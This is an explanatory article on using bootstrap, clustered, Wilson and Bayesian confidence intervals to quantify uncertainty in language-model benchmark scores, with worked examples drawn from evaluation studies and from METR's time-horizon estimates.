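# Bootstrap confidence intervals for benchmark scores and model leaderboards

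## How the bootstrap puts an interval around a benchmark score

The bootstrap is a statistical method for estimating how much a number computed from data would change if someone collected the data again. It draws new data sets at random from the existing data and recomputes the number on each. Bradley Efron introduced it in 1979. People who evaluate language models use it to put error bars on benchmark scores and on leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena. A benchmark is a fixed set of items (questions or tasks), each with a rule for scoring a model's answer, and the benchmark score is usually the mean of the item scores.

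### What a score estimates

Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 items correctly. Its score on those items is exactly 70%, but this is only an estimate of how it would do on other questions of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this generalization explicit by treating the items as a random draw from a super-population, an imagined, infinitely large pool of items. The goal is then to estimate $\mu$, the model's mean score over the whole pool. A different draw of 200 items could have given a different score.

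The assumption that items are a random sample is, strictly speaking, false for most benchmarks, because their creators write, filter and select the items. Engineers at the job-search company Indeed, who published a study of bootstrap methods for language models in July 2026, interpret the interval in two ways. For MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark across fourteen subjects, they imagine a larger pool of similarly hard problems that passed the same filter. For curated test sets in general, they interpret the interval more modestly, as a measure of how sensitive the score is to the particular items in the set. Both interpretations use the same calculation, but the more modest one seems safer for a public benchmark.

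The standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate would have over repeated draws of the data. For a mean it has a formula. The central limit theorem guarantees that the mean of many independent scores with finite variance is roughly normally distributed around $\mu$, and the standard error is approximately

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on item $i$, $\bar{s}$ the mean score and $n$ the number of items. When every score is 0 or 1, this comes to $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$, give or take the difference between $n$ and $n-1$. For 140 out of 200 the result is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/200} = 0.0324$, or 3.24 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the normal-approximation interval, 63.6% to 76.4%.

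The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure, which is meant to produce a range containing the true value in 95% of repeated draws. Coverage is the share of draws in which the range actually contains it. A procedure labeled 95% may have only 88% coverage. Statisticians can't detect this shortfall from a single interval, so they usually measure coverage by simulating many datasets with a known true value and counting how often the interval contains it.

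### Efron's procedure

Nobody can go back to the super-population for another 200 items. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, lets the observed sample stand in for it:

1. Give each of the $n$ observed scores probability $1/n$.
2. Draw $n$ scores from that distribution, with replacement. This is a bootstrap resample. With 200 items, a typical resample omits about 37% of them and contains others two or three times.
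3. Compute the statistic on the resample and note how far it lands from the statistic on the original data. The distribution of these differences approximates the distribution of the original estimate's own error.

The scores must be drawn with replacement, because otherwise every resample would be the same 200 scores in a new order, with the same mean. In most applications, a computer repeats steps 2 and 3 thousands of times and works from the histogram of results. The standard deviation of the recomputed statistics is the bootstrap standard error.

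Efron's "simplest possible example" of the method is the benchmark case, where the data are all zeros and ones. Each of the 200 draws in a resample is a correct answer with probability 0.7, independently of the others, so the number correct follows a binomial distribution. Its mean is 140 and its variance is $200 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42$, so its standard deviation is 6.48 answers, or 3.24 percentage points. This matches the formula exactly and requires no simulation. For means of scores other than 0 and 1, the agreement is nearly as close. The bootstrap divides by $n$ where the general formula divides by $n-1$, so in the running example the bootstrap gives 3.24 points and the general formula gives 3.25.

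Simulation therefore only adds noise to a standard error that algebra already gives. With $B$ resamples, the relative noise in a bootstrap standard error is about $1/\sqrt{2B}$, so a thousand resamples give 3.24 points, plus or minus 0.07, and a hundred thousand reduce that noise to 0.007. Adding resamples doesn't narrow the interval around the score or move it closer to the truth. That requires more items. At the same accuracy, 800 items give an interval of 66.8% to 73.2%, which is half as wide.

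The bootstrap is useful for statistics whose standard error has no convenient formula, such as the median. The median's standard error depends on the unknown density of the data near the middle, and the older jackknife method, which leaves out one observation at a time and recomputes, fails to estimate it even in very large samples. Efron simulated 200 samples of 13 observations each and bootstrapped a scaled measure of the median's typical error. The true value was 0.95. The bootstrap estimates averaged 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.31 across samples, so they were close on average but individually rather rough.

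### From resamples to an interval

One way to compute the interval is to take the benchmark score plus or minus 1.96 times the bootstrap standard error. This forces the interval to be symmetric around the score. Several other methods avoid this by using the whole histogram of bootstrap scores.

The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled statistics. In the running example those are 127 and 152 correct answers, so the interval is 63.5% to 76.0%. The interval reflects any skew in the histogram, and for an accuracy it always stays between 0% and 100%.

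The basic interval, also called the pivot interval, takes step 3 of Efron's procedure more literally. If resampled statistics scatter around the estimate the way estimates scatter around the truth, then the errors should be subtracted from the estimate. Writing $\hat\theta$ for the estimate and $q$ for the percentiles of the resampled statistics, the interval is

$$[\,2\hat\theta - q_{97.5},\; 2\hat\theta - q_{2.5}\,]$$

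which reflects the percentile interval about the estimate. The University of Idaho's *The Percentile, Residual, and BCA methods for Bootstrap confidence intervals*, a course note, gives the same construction under the name "residual method". It corrects for bias. If resampled values tend to land above the estimate, the estimate itself probably sits above the truth, and the basic interval shifts down where the percentile interval shifts up. The price is an assumption that errors have the same distribution whatever the true value is. Accuracies near 100% break that assumption visibly: for 98 correct out of 100, the basic interval is 96% to 101%.

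The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, BCa for short, keeps the percentile idea but chooses different percentiles. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, define its endpoint at level $\alpha$ as the resampled value at the percentile

$$\Phi\!\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0+z_\alpha}{1-a(z_0+z_\alpha)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_\alpha$ the normal quantile (−1.96 and 1.96 for a 95% interval). The constant $z_0$ corrects for bias. It comes from the share of resampled values that fall below the original estimate, and it is zero when that share is one half. The constant $a$, the acceleration, corrects for a standard error that changes as the true value changes. With both at zero, BCa reduces to the percentile interval.

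One of DiCiccio and Efron's examples shows how large the adjustment can be. They estimated the largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, a statistic with a strongly skewed distribution, from blood-cell counts of 20 HIV patients before and after treatment. Of 2,000 data sets simulated from a fitted normal model, 1,179 gave a value below the original estimate of 1.68, which makes $z_0$ 0.226; $a$ was 0.105. For a 90% interval, the formula gave the 15.7th and 99.5th percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th. The BCa interval was 1.10 to 3.18, compared with 0.80 to 2.55 from the normal approximation. In theory, the coverage error of a one-sided BCa interval shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while that of the normal approximation shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. DiCiccio and Efron add that the small-sample advantage has looked less striking when the method resamples raw data without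 assuming a distribution, as it does with benchmark items.

BCa barely changes the interval for a plain accuracy. With 140 correct answers out of 200, both constants are about −0.01 and the interval does not move. However, mishandling ties can introduce an error. About 6% of resamples contain exactly 140 correct answers, and a program that counts none of them as "below the estimate" will compute $z_0$ as −0.09 and shift the interval down half a point, to between 63.0% and 75.5%. The statistics package MedCalc avoids this by counting half of the ties as below the estimate.

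| Interval | Rule | 140 correct of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | 63.6% to 76.4% |
| Percentile | 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of resamples | 63.5% to 76.0% |
| Basic (pivot) | twice the estimate, minus those percentiles | 64.0% to 76.5% |
| BCa, counting half of ties | about the 2.2nd to the 97.1st percentile | 63.5% to 76.0% |

Intervals need more resamples than standard errors do because they depend on the tails of the histogram, where few resamples fall. DiCiccio and Efron recommend about 2,000, ten times what a standard error requires. Even with that many, the interval can change with the random seed. In the example, a resample has 152 or fewer correct answers with probability 97.51%, which is so close to the 97.5% cut-off that the percentile interval will often end at 76.0% with one seed and 76.5% with another.

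### Whether a plain mean needs the bootstrap

Miller observes that bootstrapping the standard error of a mean is common practice, citing OpenAI's evaluation framework, but calls it "unnecessary unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used". The central limit theorem applies to any benchmark with many items and scores of finite variance, so an interval can be calculated without simulation. Efron and Gong (1983), themselves proponents of the bootstrap, described the theme of such methods as substituting computing power for theoretical analysis, and granted that a good parametric analysis can be far more efficient where one is appropriate.

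Indeed's engineers quote Miller's sentence and agree "to some extent" that the bootstrap is unnecessary, but they reply that this doesn't make it inappropriate and that exceptions are common in their work. These include metrics that are not simple means, skewed quantities such as cost or latency per call, comparisons of models whose outputs are not numbers, and cases where nobody has derived a formula. A team that moves from one run per item to five, or from accuracy to another metric, may need a new formula. With the bootstrap, it only changes what it resamples or what it computes on each resample. The engineers strongly recommend the bootstrap to teams that want a single method for everything.

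In Indeed's simulations, the two methods gave accuracy intervals with nearly identical coverage and width, and BCa brought no measurable gain. Indeed's engineers also tried Cohen's κ, which measures agreement between predicted and true labels after allowing for chance. For κ, BCa consistently raised coverage by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, though each individual gain was within the noise. When the model ran once per item, a 1969 formula for κ matched the bootstrap almost exactly. The engineers know of no clean way to extend the formula to several runs, whereas the bootstrap needed no new derivation.

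So the bootstrap is useful here because it saves labour and avoids mistakes. Miller describes one such mistake. The technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula for 0/1 scores throughout, including on metrics such as F1 that award fractional credit, where it tends to make intervals too wide. Resampling the items would have handled the fractional scores correctly even if nobody had noticed them.

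Skewed costs are a weaker reason to use the bootstrap than they first appear. An average cost is still a mean, so the bootstrap standard error agrees with the formula there too, and any gain has to come from the shape of the interval. Hesterberg (2014) argues that a textbook $t$ interval needs closer to 5,000 observations than the usual 30, but also that the percentile bootstrap "badly under-covers in small samples." BCa may help, although Indeed's engineers caution that its two constants are noisiest when the data are few and skewed, which is when the correction matters most.

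### What evaluation software computes

Current tools mostly follow Miller's advice on means. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by default reports accuracy and a standard error from the central limit theorem for its standard correct-or-incorrect scorers. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, the reference manual for these functions, users can also request a bootstrap standard error from 1,000 resamples or a confidence interval. The confidence interval uses Student's $t$ distribution by default, which makes it slightly wider than a normal interval when there are few items, but users can switch to a percentile bootstrap for skewed scores. For scores of 0 or 1, UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* instead recommends the Wilson interval, which works better on small test sets and near 0% or 100%.

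EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness is an open-source framework for running benchmarks. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, the program applies the standard-error formula for a mean when a metric is a plain mean of its item scores, and bootstraps every other aggregation. Accuracy and exact-match scores are therefore never resampled. The bootstrap handles perplexity (an exponential of the average log-likelihood), the translation metrics BLEU, chrF and TER, and two classification measures, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient. BLEU, for example, counts matching word sequences across the whole set of translations at once, so there are no item scores to average. A developer notes in a code comment that the bootstrap standard error is slightly too small because it lacks the $n-1$ correction, but that this should not matter at usual sample sizes. The shortfall is 0.25% for a mean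 of 200 scores and 5% for a mean of 10.

### Errors that every resample shares

Resampling items measures only how much the score varies with the choice of items. Any error that affects all the items alike, or is already in the recorded scores, carries over into every resample. For example, if contamination put 50 of the 200 questions in the model's training data, the observed scores already include whatever the model gained from having seen them, and so does the average resample. The bootstrap therefore centres its interval on the inflated score, and taking more resamples does not correct it. If every item leaked and the model answered all of them correctly, the interval would be a single point at 100%.

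Grading can fail in the same way. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark. The grader read only the first character of each response. When the models were told to reason step by step, their responses began with words like "The" or "Let", and average accuracy fell from 79.6% to 14.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Paired bootstrap intervals for the drop excluded zero, but the drop was an artefact of the grading. Searching the same responses for phrases such as "Final answer" recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy on average, and making each model add a single letter after its own reasoning recovered all of it.

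Testing only one prompt format causes a comparable problem. On those same 500 ARC-Challenge questions, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy differed by 37 percentage points between the best and worst of four prompts that all posed the same task. The normal-approximation interval for a score near 70% on 500 items extends about 4 points either side. An evaluator who ran only one of the four prompts would have reported that narrow interval with no sign of the larger spread, because resampling the items reuses answers to that one prompt and can't show how accuracy varies across prompts.

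Indeed's own results include a case where format and grading are hard to separate. On MMLU-Pro's biology questions, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 17.4 points lower when asked to reason step by step than when asked to answer directly, with a 95% interval of 14.8 to 19.9 points. But the grader could not find an answer in 31% of the step-by-step responses, against 2% of the direct ones, and marked them all wrong. In most of these failures, the model replied that it was ready for the question, apparently missing the one already in the prompt. Indeed's engineers suspect that fixing the format might eliminate the gap.

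## Related questions and repeated runs: choosing what to resample

The formula and the bootstrap described so far both assume that a benchmark's items are independent draws, but in many benchmarks they aren't. Reading tests include several questions about one passage, the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from only 12 repositories, and evaluators often run a model several times on the same item. These groups are called clusters, and a model's results within a cluster tend to be correlated. For example, a model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong.

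### How clustering widens the standard error

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the scores of two items in the same cluster. Clustering makes no difference when ρ = 0, while at ρ = 1 a second item in a cluster just repeats the first item's score.

Suppose each of $n$ items has a score with variance $\sigma^2$, and the items come in clusters of $m$. A cluster's total score has variance $m\sigma^2$ from the items taken singly, plus $m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$ because they move together. Adding up the clusters and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the benchmark mean:

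$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, a quantity from survey sampling.

Suppose a model scores 70% on 100 questions, ten on each of ten passages, with a within-passage correlation of ρ = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 questions carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. The standard error is 8.8 points, compared with 4.6 if all the questions were independent. An ordinary bootstrap still gives 4.6 because it resamples questions one at a time, ignoring which passage they belong to. Its 95% interval is roughly 61% to 79%, but intervals built this way would contain the true value in only about 69% of repeated draws of the benchmark.

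Writing more questions about the same ten passages would hardly reduce the standard error. Even an unlimited number would only lower it to 7.9 points, whereas 100 questions spread over 50 passages would lower it to 5.2.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which needs neither a value for ρ nor clusters of equal size:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_{i<j} d_{i,c}\,d_{j,c}}$$

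Here $SE$ is the ordinary ("naive") standard error and $d_{i,c}$ is the score on item $i$ of cluster $c$ minus the benchmark mean. The sum runs over every pair of items in the same cluster. A pair adds to the variance when both scores lie on the same side of the mean and subtracts from it when they lie on opposite sides. If the scores within clusters are unrelated, these contributions roughly cancel and the result is close to the naive standard error.

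Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which repeats 250 grade-school maths questions in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

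Squaring the ratio gives the design effect. For DROP it is about 9.3, so its 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H has about a third as many questions but gives a much more precise score, because it has more passages and the questions within each passage are less alike. If its clusters were all the same size, its ρ would be about 0.09, compared with 0.28 for MGSM. Miller concludes that the Llama 3 report's intervals for reading-comprehension benchmarks, which ignored clusters, are probably too narrow.

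### Which units to redraw

An evaluator can bootstrap clustered data without a new formula, but has to decide which units to resample. Three schemes are common.

A cluster bootstrap on the ten-passage example draws ten passages with replacement, keeps every question on each passage drawn, and computes the mean score. Repeating this thousands of times shows how the score would vary with a different set of passages. When clusters are the same size, the standard error matches Miller's formula almost exactly.

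A hierarchical bootstrap resamples the passages and then the questions within each chosen passage, to capture variation at both levels. But a passage's observed average already reflects chance variation in which questions someone wrote about it, so resampling the questions adds that variation a second time.

A stratified bootstrap keeps all ten passages and redraws only the questions within each. It estimates how the score would vary with other questions on these same passages.

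| Scheme | What changes between resamples | Standard error in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | questions, ignoring passages | 4.6 points |
| Stratified | questions within fixed passages | 3.8 points |
| Cluster | whole passages | 8.8 points |
| Hierarchical | passages, then questions within them | about 9.6 points |

(These figures leave out a small downward bias that comes from having only ten passages.)

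The stratified and cluster figures are both correct, but for different questions. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, by Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), reports both kinds of resampling on one set of results. A syntactic language model generates a sentence together with its grammatical tree. One such model, TGTree, averaged 55.88% over eleven multiple-choice tasks, and a control called Pause-2 averaged 55.80%. Pause-2 had no trees but inserted two dummy tokens after each text token to use similar computation.

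Wang and colleagues first resampled the questions within each task, using the same draws for every model. TGTree led by 4.2 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, with an interval of 2.0 to 6.3. Pause-2 led by 0.9 points on HellaSwag, and the other nine intervals included zero. Combining the eleven intervals as if the tasks were independent gives a difference in averages of 0.08 points, plus or minus about 0.8, so the two models are level on these particular tasks.

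They then resampled whole tasks. TGTree ranked first in 52.18% of resamples and Pause-2 in 42.27%. Without BoolQ, the shares were 27.00% and 67.30%. So which model looks better on average depends on whether BoolQ belongs in the suite, and adding more BoolQ questions would not settle that.

Resampling tasks also gave TGTree's own average an interval of 48.4% to 63.1%, compared with about ±0.9 points when the tasks stay fixed. Much of that width reflects differences in task difficulty, with TGTree scoring 38% on MMLU and 75% on PIQA. The ranking shares avoid this problem because every model is scored on the same redrawn tasks. But nobody drew the eleven tasks at random from a larger population, and Wang and colleagues sensibly describe these intervals as measuring sensitivity to the make-up of the suite.

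### Several runs of the same item

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so evaluators often run each item several times. Each item is then a cluster of runs. Miller warns against pooling all the answers as though each came from a new question. If the correlation ρ between runs of the same item were 1/3, pooling five runs per item this way would make the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.5.

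Indeed's engineers compared five schemes for bootstrapping such data. They simulated a classifier that chooses among four labels and is correct 70% of the time on a single run. They ran 2,000 trials, each with 200 inputs and 5,000 bootstrap resamples. The first scheme in the table used one run per input and the others used five.

| Scheme | What a resample contains | Coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|
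| One run | redrawn inputs, one run each | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
| Single-draw | redrawn inputs, one of the five runs picked at random | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
| Cluster | redrawn inputs, all five runs kept | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Hierarchical | redrawn inputs, runs redrawn within each | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Majority answer | redrawn inputs, most common of the five answers | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

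The cluster bootstrap performs best, with close to 95% coverage and the narrowest intervals. The single-draw scheme computes its estimate from all five runs but its spread from only one, so its intervals are more than twice as wide as necessary. The hierarchical scheme counts the variation between runs roughly twice. In this simulation, that should widen the interval by about 31%, which is what the engineers observed.

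The majority-answer scheme fails because it estimates the accuracy of a majority vote rather than of a single run. Suppose there are only two labels and every run is correct with probability 0.7. The majority of three runs is then correct with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$, and the majority of five about 84% of the time. An interval around the majority's accuracy will almost never include 70%. It would be the right interval for a product that takes a majority vote before it answers.

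The normal approximation that nearly matched the bootstrap in Indeed's simulations was computed from the 200 per-input averages. Here its intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time, and their mean width was 5.94 points, compared with 5.92 for the bootstrap. Each coverage figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

The large gaps between schemes partly reflect an unusually low ρ of 0.025: the simulated inputs hardly differed in difficulty, so nearly all the variation came from the runs. As ρ rises, the single-draw and hierarchical intervals approach the cluster interval. The same correlation determines whether extra runs are worth paying for. With $N$ items and $k$ runs of each, the width of the interval is proportional to

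$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{Nk}}$$

More items can shrink the interval's width without limit, but more runs can never bring it below a fraction $\sqrt{\rho}$ of its single-run value. In the simulation, five runs cut the width to 47% of what one run gave, as the formula predicts. The reduction varies far more in real data. When Indeed's engineers compared step-by-step with direct answers on MMLU-Pro maths questions, ρ for the difference was 0.02 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.89 for Gemma 3 12B. Five runs cut the width to 46% for Qwen but only to 97% for Gemma. The engineers suggest starting with three or five runs, estimating ρ from those, and then deciding whether to do more.

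### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, uses a hierarchical bootstrap for its widely quoted 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of human time and finds where it crosses 50%. Because the estimate is a point on a fitted curve, the bootstrap is more useful here than for a plain mean. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks in 79 families in the suite that METR used through May 2026.

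METR (2026) sets out the procedure in a March note on its modelling assumptions. For each model:

1. Draw task families with replacement.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each task drawn, draw attempts with replacement.
4. Recompute the weights, which reduce the influence of each task in a large family, and refit the curve.

Drawing families first matters because attempts within a family provide much less evidence than the same number of independent attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators run each task six times. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks was about 50%, the correlation ρ between runs of a task would be roughly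 0.67, and six runs would be worth about 1.4 independent ones.

The resulting intervals are very wide. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to the best models having nearly exhausted the task suite. The upper bounds are farthest from the estimates because the suite had few long tasks, and none over 30 hours, to show where a strong model starts to fail. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

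These figures predate METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20. The update added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty. In a check described in its March note, for example, METR dropped the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, and Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Both figures are well inside the bootstrap interval.

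Indeed's results suggest that redrawing tasks and attempts within families makes METR's intervals somewhat too wide, by an amount that depends on how much of the variation lies within families. The intervals also omit uncertainty about the kind of curve and the human times, because METR refits the same kind of curve to the same times in every resample. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the analysis, which widened the intervals by 14%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

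METR's confidence intervals for how fast horizons double also need careful interpretation. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR (2026) explained that the intervals describe how the trend might change with an entirely new set of tasks. The old and new suites shared many tasks, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it appears.

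### When there are only a few clusters

A cluster bootstrap estimates the variation between clusters from the clusters in the sample. This works well with hundreds of passages but is unreliable with ten. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the failure on real evaluation results by repeatedly drawing small test sets from a larger pool with a known score.

GSM-Symbolic turns grade-school maths questions into templates and fills in each template many times. Qiu ran a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, and drew 100 problems at a time from varying numbers of templates. The templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in success, so a second problem from the same template added little information.

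| Templates × problems | Actual standard deviation | Coverage, ignoring clusters | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The interval computed without regard to clusters stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, while the true spread more than tripled. The cluster bootstrap did much better, but with ten templates its interval still missed the true value 15% of the time.

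Qiu used the published results of 129 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified and drew 40 tasks at a time. The cluster bootstrap's coverage was 0.91 with eight repositories of five tasks each, 0.82 with four repositories of ten tasks each, 0.53 with two repositories of 20 tasks each, and 0.00 with all 40 tasks from one repository.

With one repository, every resample consists of that same repository, so every resampled score is identical and the interval has zero width. The forty tasks show how much scores vary within Django, for example, but not how Django differs from other projects. Miller's formula also gives zero width, because deviations from the mean within a single cluster must add up to zero. An interval that ignored the clustering still had coverage of 0.83, so the supposedly correct method did far worse here than the naive one.

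With two repositories, a resample contains the first one twice, the second one twice, or one of each. A percentile interval then runs from one repository's success rate to the other's. It contains the true value only when the two rates fall on opposite sides of that value, which should happen about half the time and is consistent with Qiu's 0.53. More generally, with $G$ equal clusters the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of about $\sqrt{(G-1)/G}$, which makes it 5% too small for ten clusters and 29% too small for two. The standard error estimate is also very noisy when $G$ is small, which lowers coverage further.

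Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from data outside the test set, either earlier systems' results on the same benchmark or a pilot study on other questions, and multiply the naive standard error by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. For ten templates of ten problems, the pilot gave ρ = 0.74 and a multiplier of 2.77, which raised the standard error from about 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. Coverage on the concentrated test sets returned to 0.93–0.98 on GSM-Symbolic and 0.94–0.95 on SWE-bench, even with a single repository. On SWE-bench, estimating ρ from three earlier submissions worked nearly as well as using ten.

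But the borrowed value has to suit the new model. Across SWE-bench submissions, ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073, so Qiu offers the correction for a typical submission and advises teams to re-estimate ρ once they have their own results. The value also has to suit the way the evaluator chooses items. Qiu grouped the problems of another maths benchmark, MATH-500, by subject and difficulty. The naive interval's coverage was only 0.58 when each draw took all its problems from 12 of the 35 groups, but 0.99 when each draw kept the same mix of groups. An evaluator who always uses the same mix should stratify by group instead of treating the groups as random clusters.

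The correction did not work for pass@16, the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds. Coverage reached only 0.85 with 20 templates of five problems and 0.76 with 10 templates of ten problems. Pilot estimates of ρ ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 depending on which questions the pilot included. A larger pilot, with 24 source questions instead of 15, raised coverage to 0.88 and 0.82 respectively, so noise in the estimates of ρ explains part of the problem. Qiu suspects that the simple multiplier also omits features of the sampling plan that matter more for pass@16, but could not separate the two causes. Qiu recommends labeling such intervals as uncalibrated.

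## Small test sets and comparisons between two models

An ordinary bootstrap fails with few items in much the same way that a cluster bootstrap fails with few clusters. The failure is worst for scores near 0% or 100%. Suppose a model answers 18 of 20 questions correctly. The normal approximation gives an interval of 77% to 103%, which includes impossible accuracies. The percentile bootstrap gives 75% to 100%.

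If the model answers all 20 questions correctly, both intervals collapse to a single point at 100%, because the estimated standard error is zero and every bootstrap resample consists of 20 correct answers. But a model with a true accuracy of 90% will get a perfect score on 12% of such tests. Both intervals then miss the true value, so neither can have coverage above 88% for that model.

### Wilson and Bayesian intervals

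The normal approximation computes the standard error at the observed score, which is why a perfect score leaves no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, from 1927, computes it at each candidate accuracy instead. It contains every accuracy $\theta$ that satisfies

$$|\hat\theta-\theta| \le z\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the observed score and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides and solving the quadratic gives the endpoints:

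$$\frac{\hat\theta+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

The centre of the interval is the score the model would have after $z^2 \approx 3.84$ extra answers, half of them correct. For 18 correct answers out of 20, the centre is 83.6%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each accuracy is before anyone sees the answers. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1 and the model gets $S$ of $n$ items right, the updated distribution is $\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+n-S)$. The Beta-Bernoulli interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this distribution. It is a credible interval, meaning that the accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside it, given the prior and the answers.

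| Interval | 18 correct of 20 | 20 correct of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 76.9% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 75% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Beta-Bernoulli | 69.6% to 97.0% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The last Beta-Bernoulli interval excludes 100% only because it leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. The shortest interval with 95% probability runs from 86.7% to 100%.

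Whether a test set is too small for the normal approximation depends on the model's accuracy. With 100 items and a true accuracy of 95%, the normal-approximation interval has 87.7% coverage, compared with 96.6% for both the Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals. At a true accuracy of 80%, the normal approximation has 93.3% coverage and Wilson has 94.1%, so the choice between them hardly matters.

Simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) show the same weakness in the percentile bootstrap, which rarely reached 95% coverage when the true proportion was 0.95. A bootstrap regularized with pseudo-counts, a few imaginary answers added to the data, had adequate coverage. So resampling can work for scores near 100% if the distribution it draws from includes some wrong answers.

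Tests of AI agents often have even less data, because each run is expensive. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated computer-using agents with success rates based on real evaluations. With three runs of each task configuration, normal-approximation intervals contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, because many configurations had three successes or three failures. The coverage of Wilson intervals stayed near 95%.

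### Bowyer and colleagues' coverage tests

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) reply most directly to Miller's advice in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They accept that the central limit theorem (CLT) approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of items, but argue that it understates uncertainty for those with fewer than a few hundred.

The simulation used 100 true accuracies drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%. For each accuracy, it generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 in all. Every bootstrap interval used 10,000 resamples, so too few resamples can't explain the bootstrap's results.

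At 100 items, normal-approximation intervals labeled 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The percentile bootstrap also had coverage below 95%, and both methods did worse on smaller data sets. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the intended coverage at every size. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method that guarantees at least 95% coverage, was wider than necessary.

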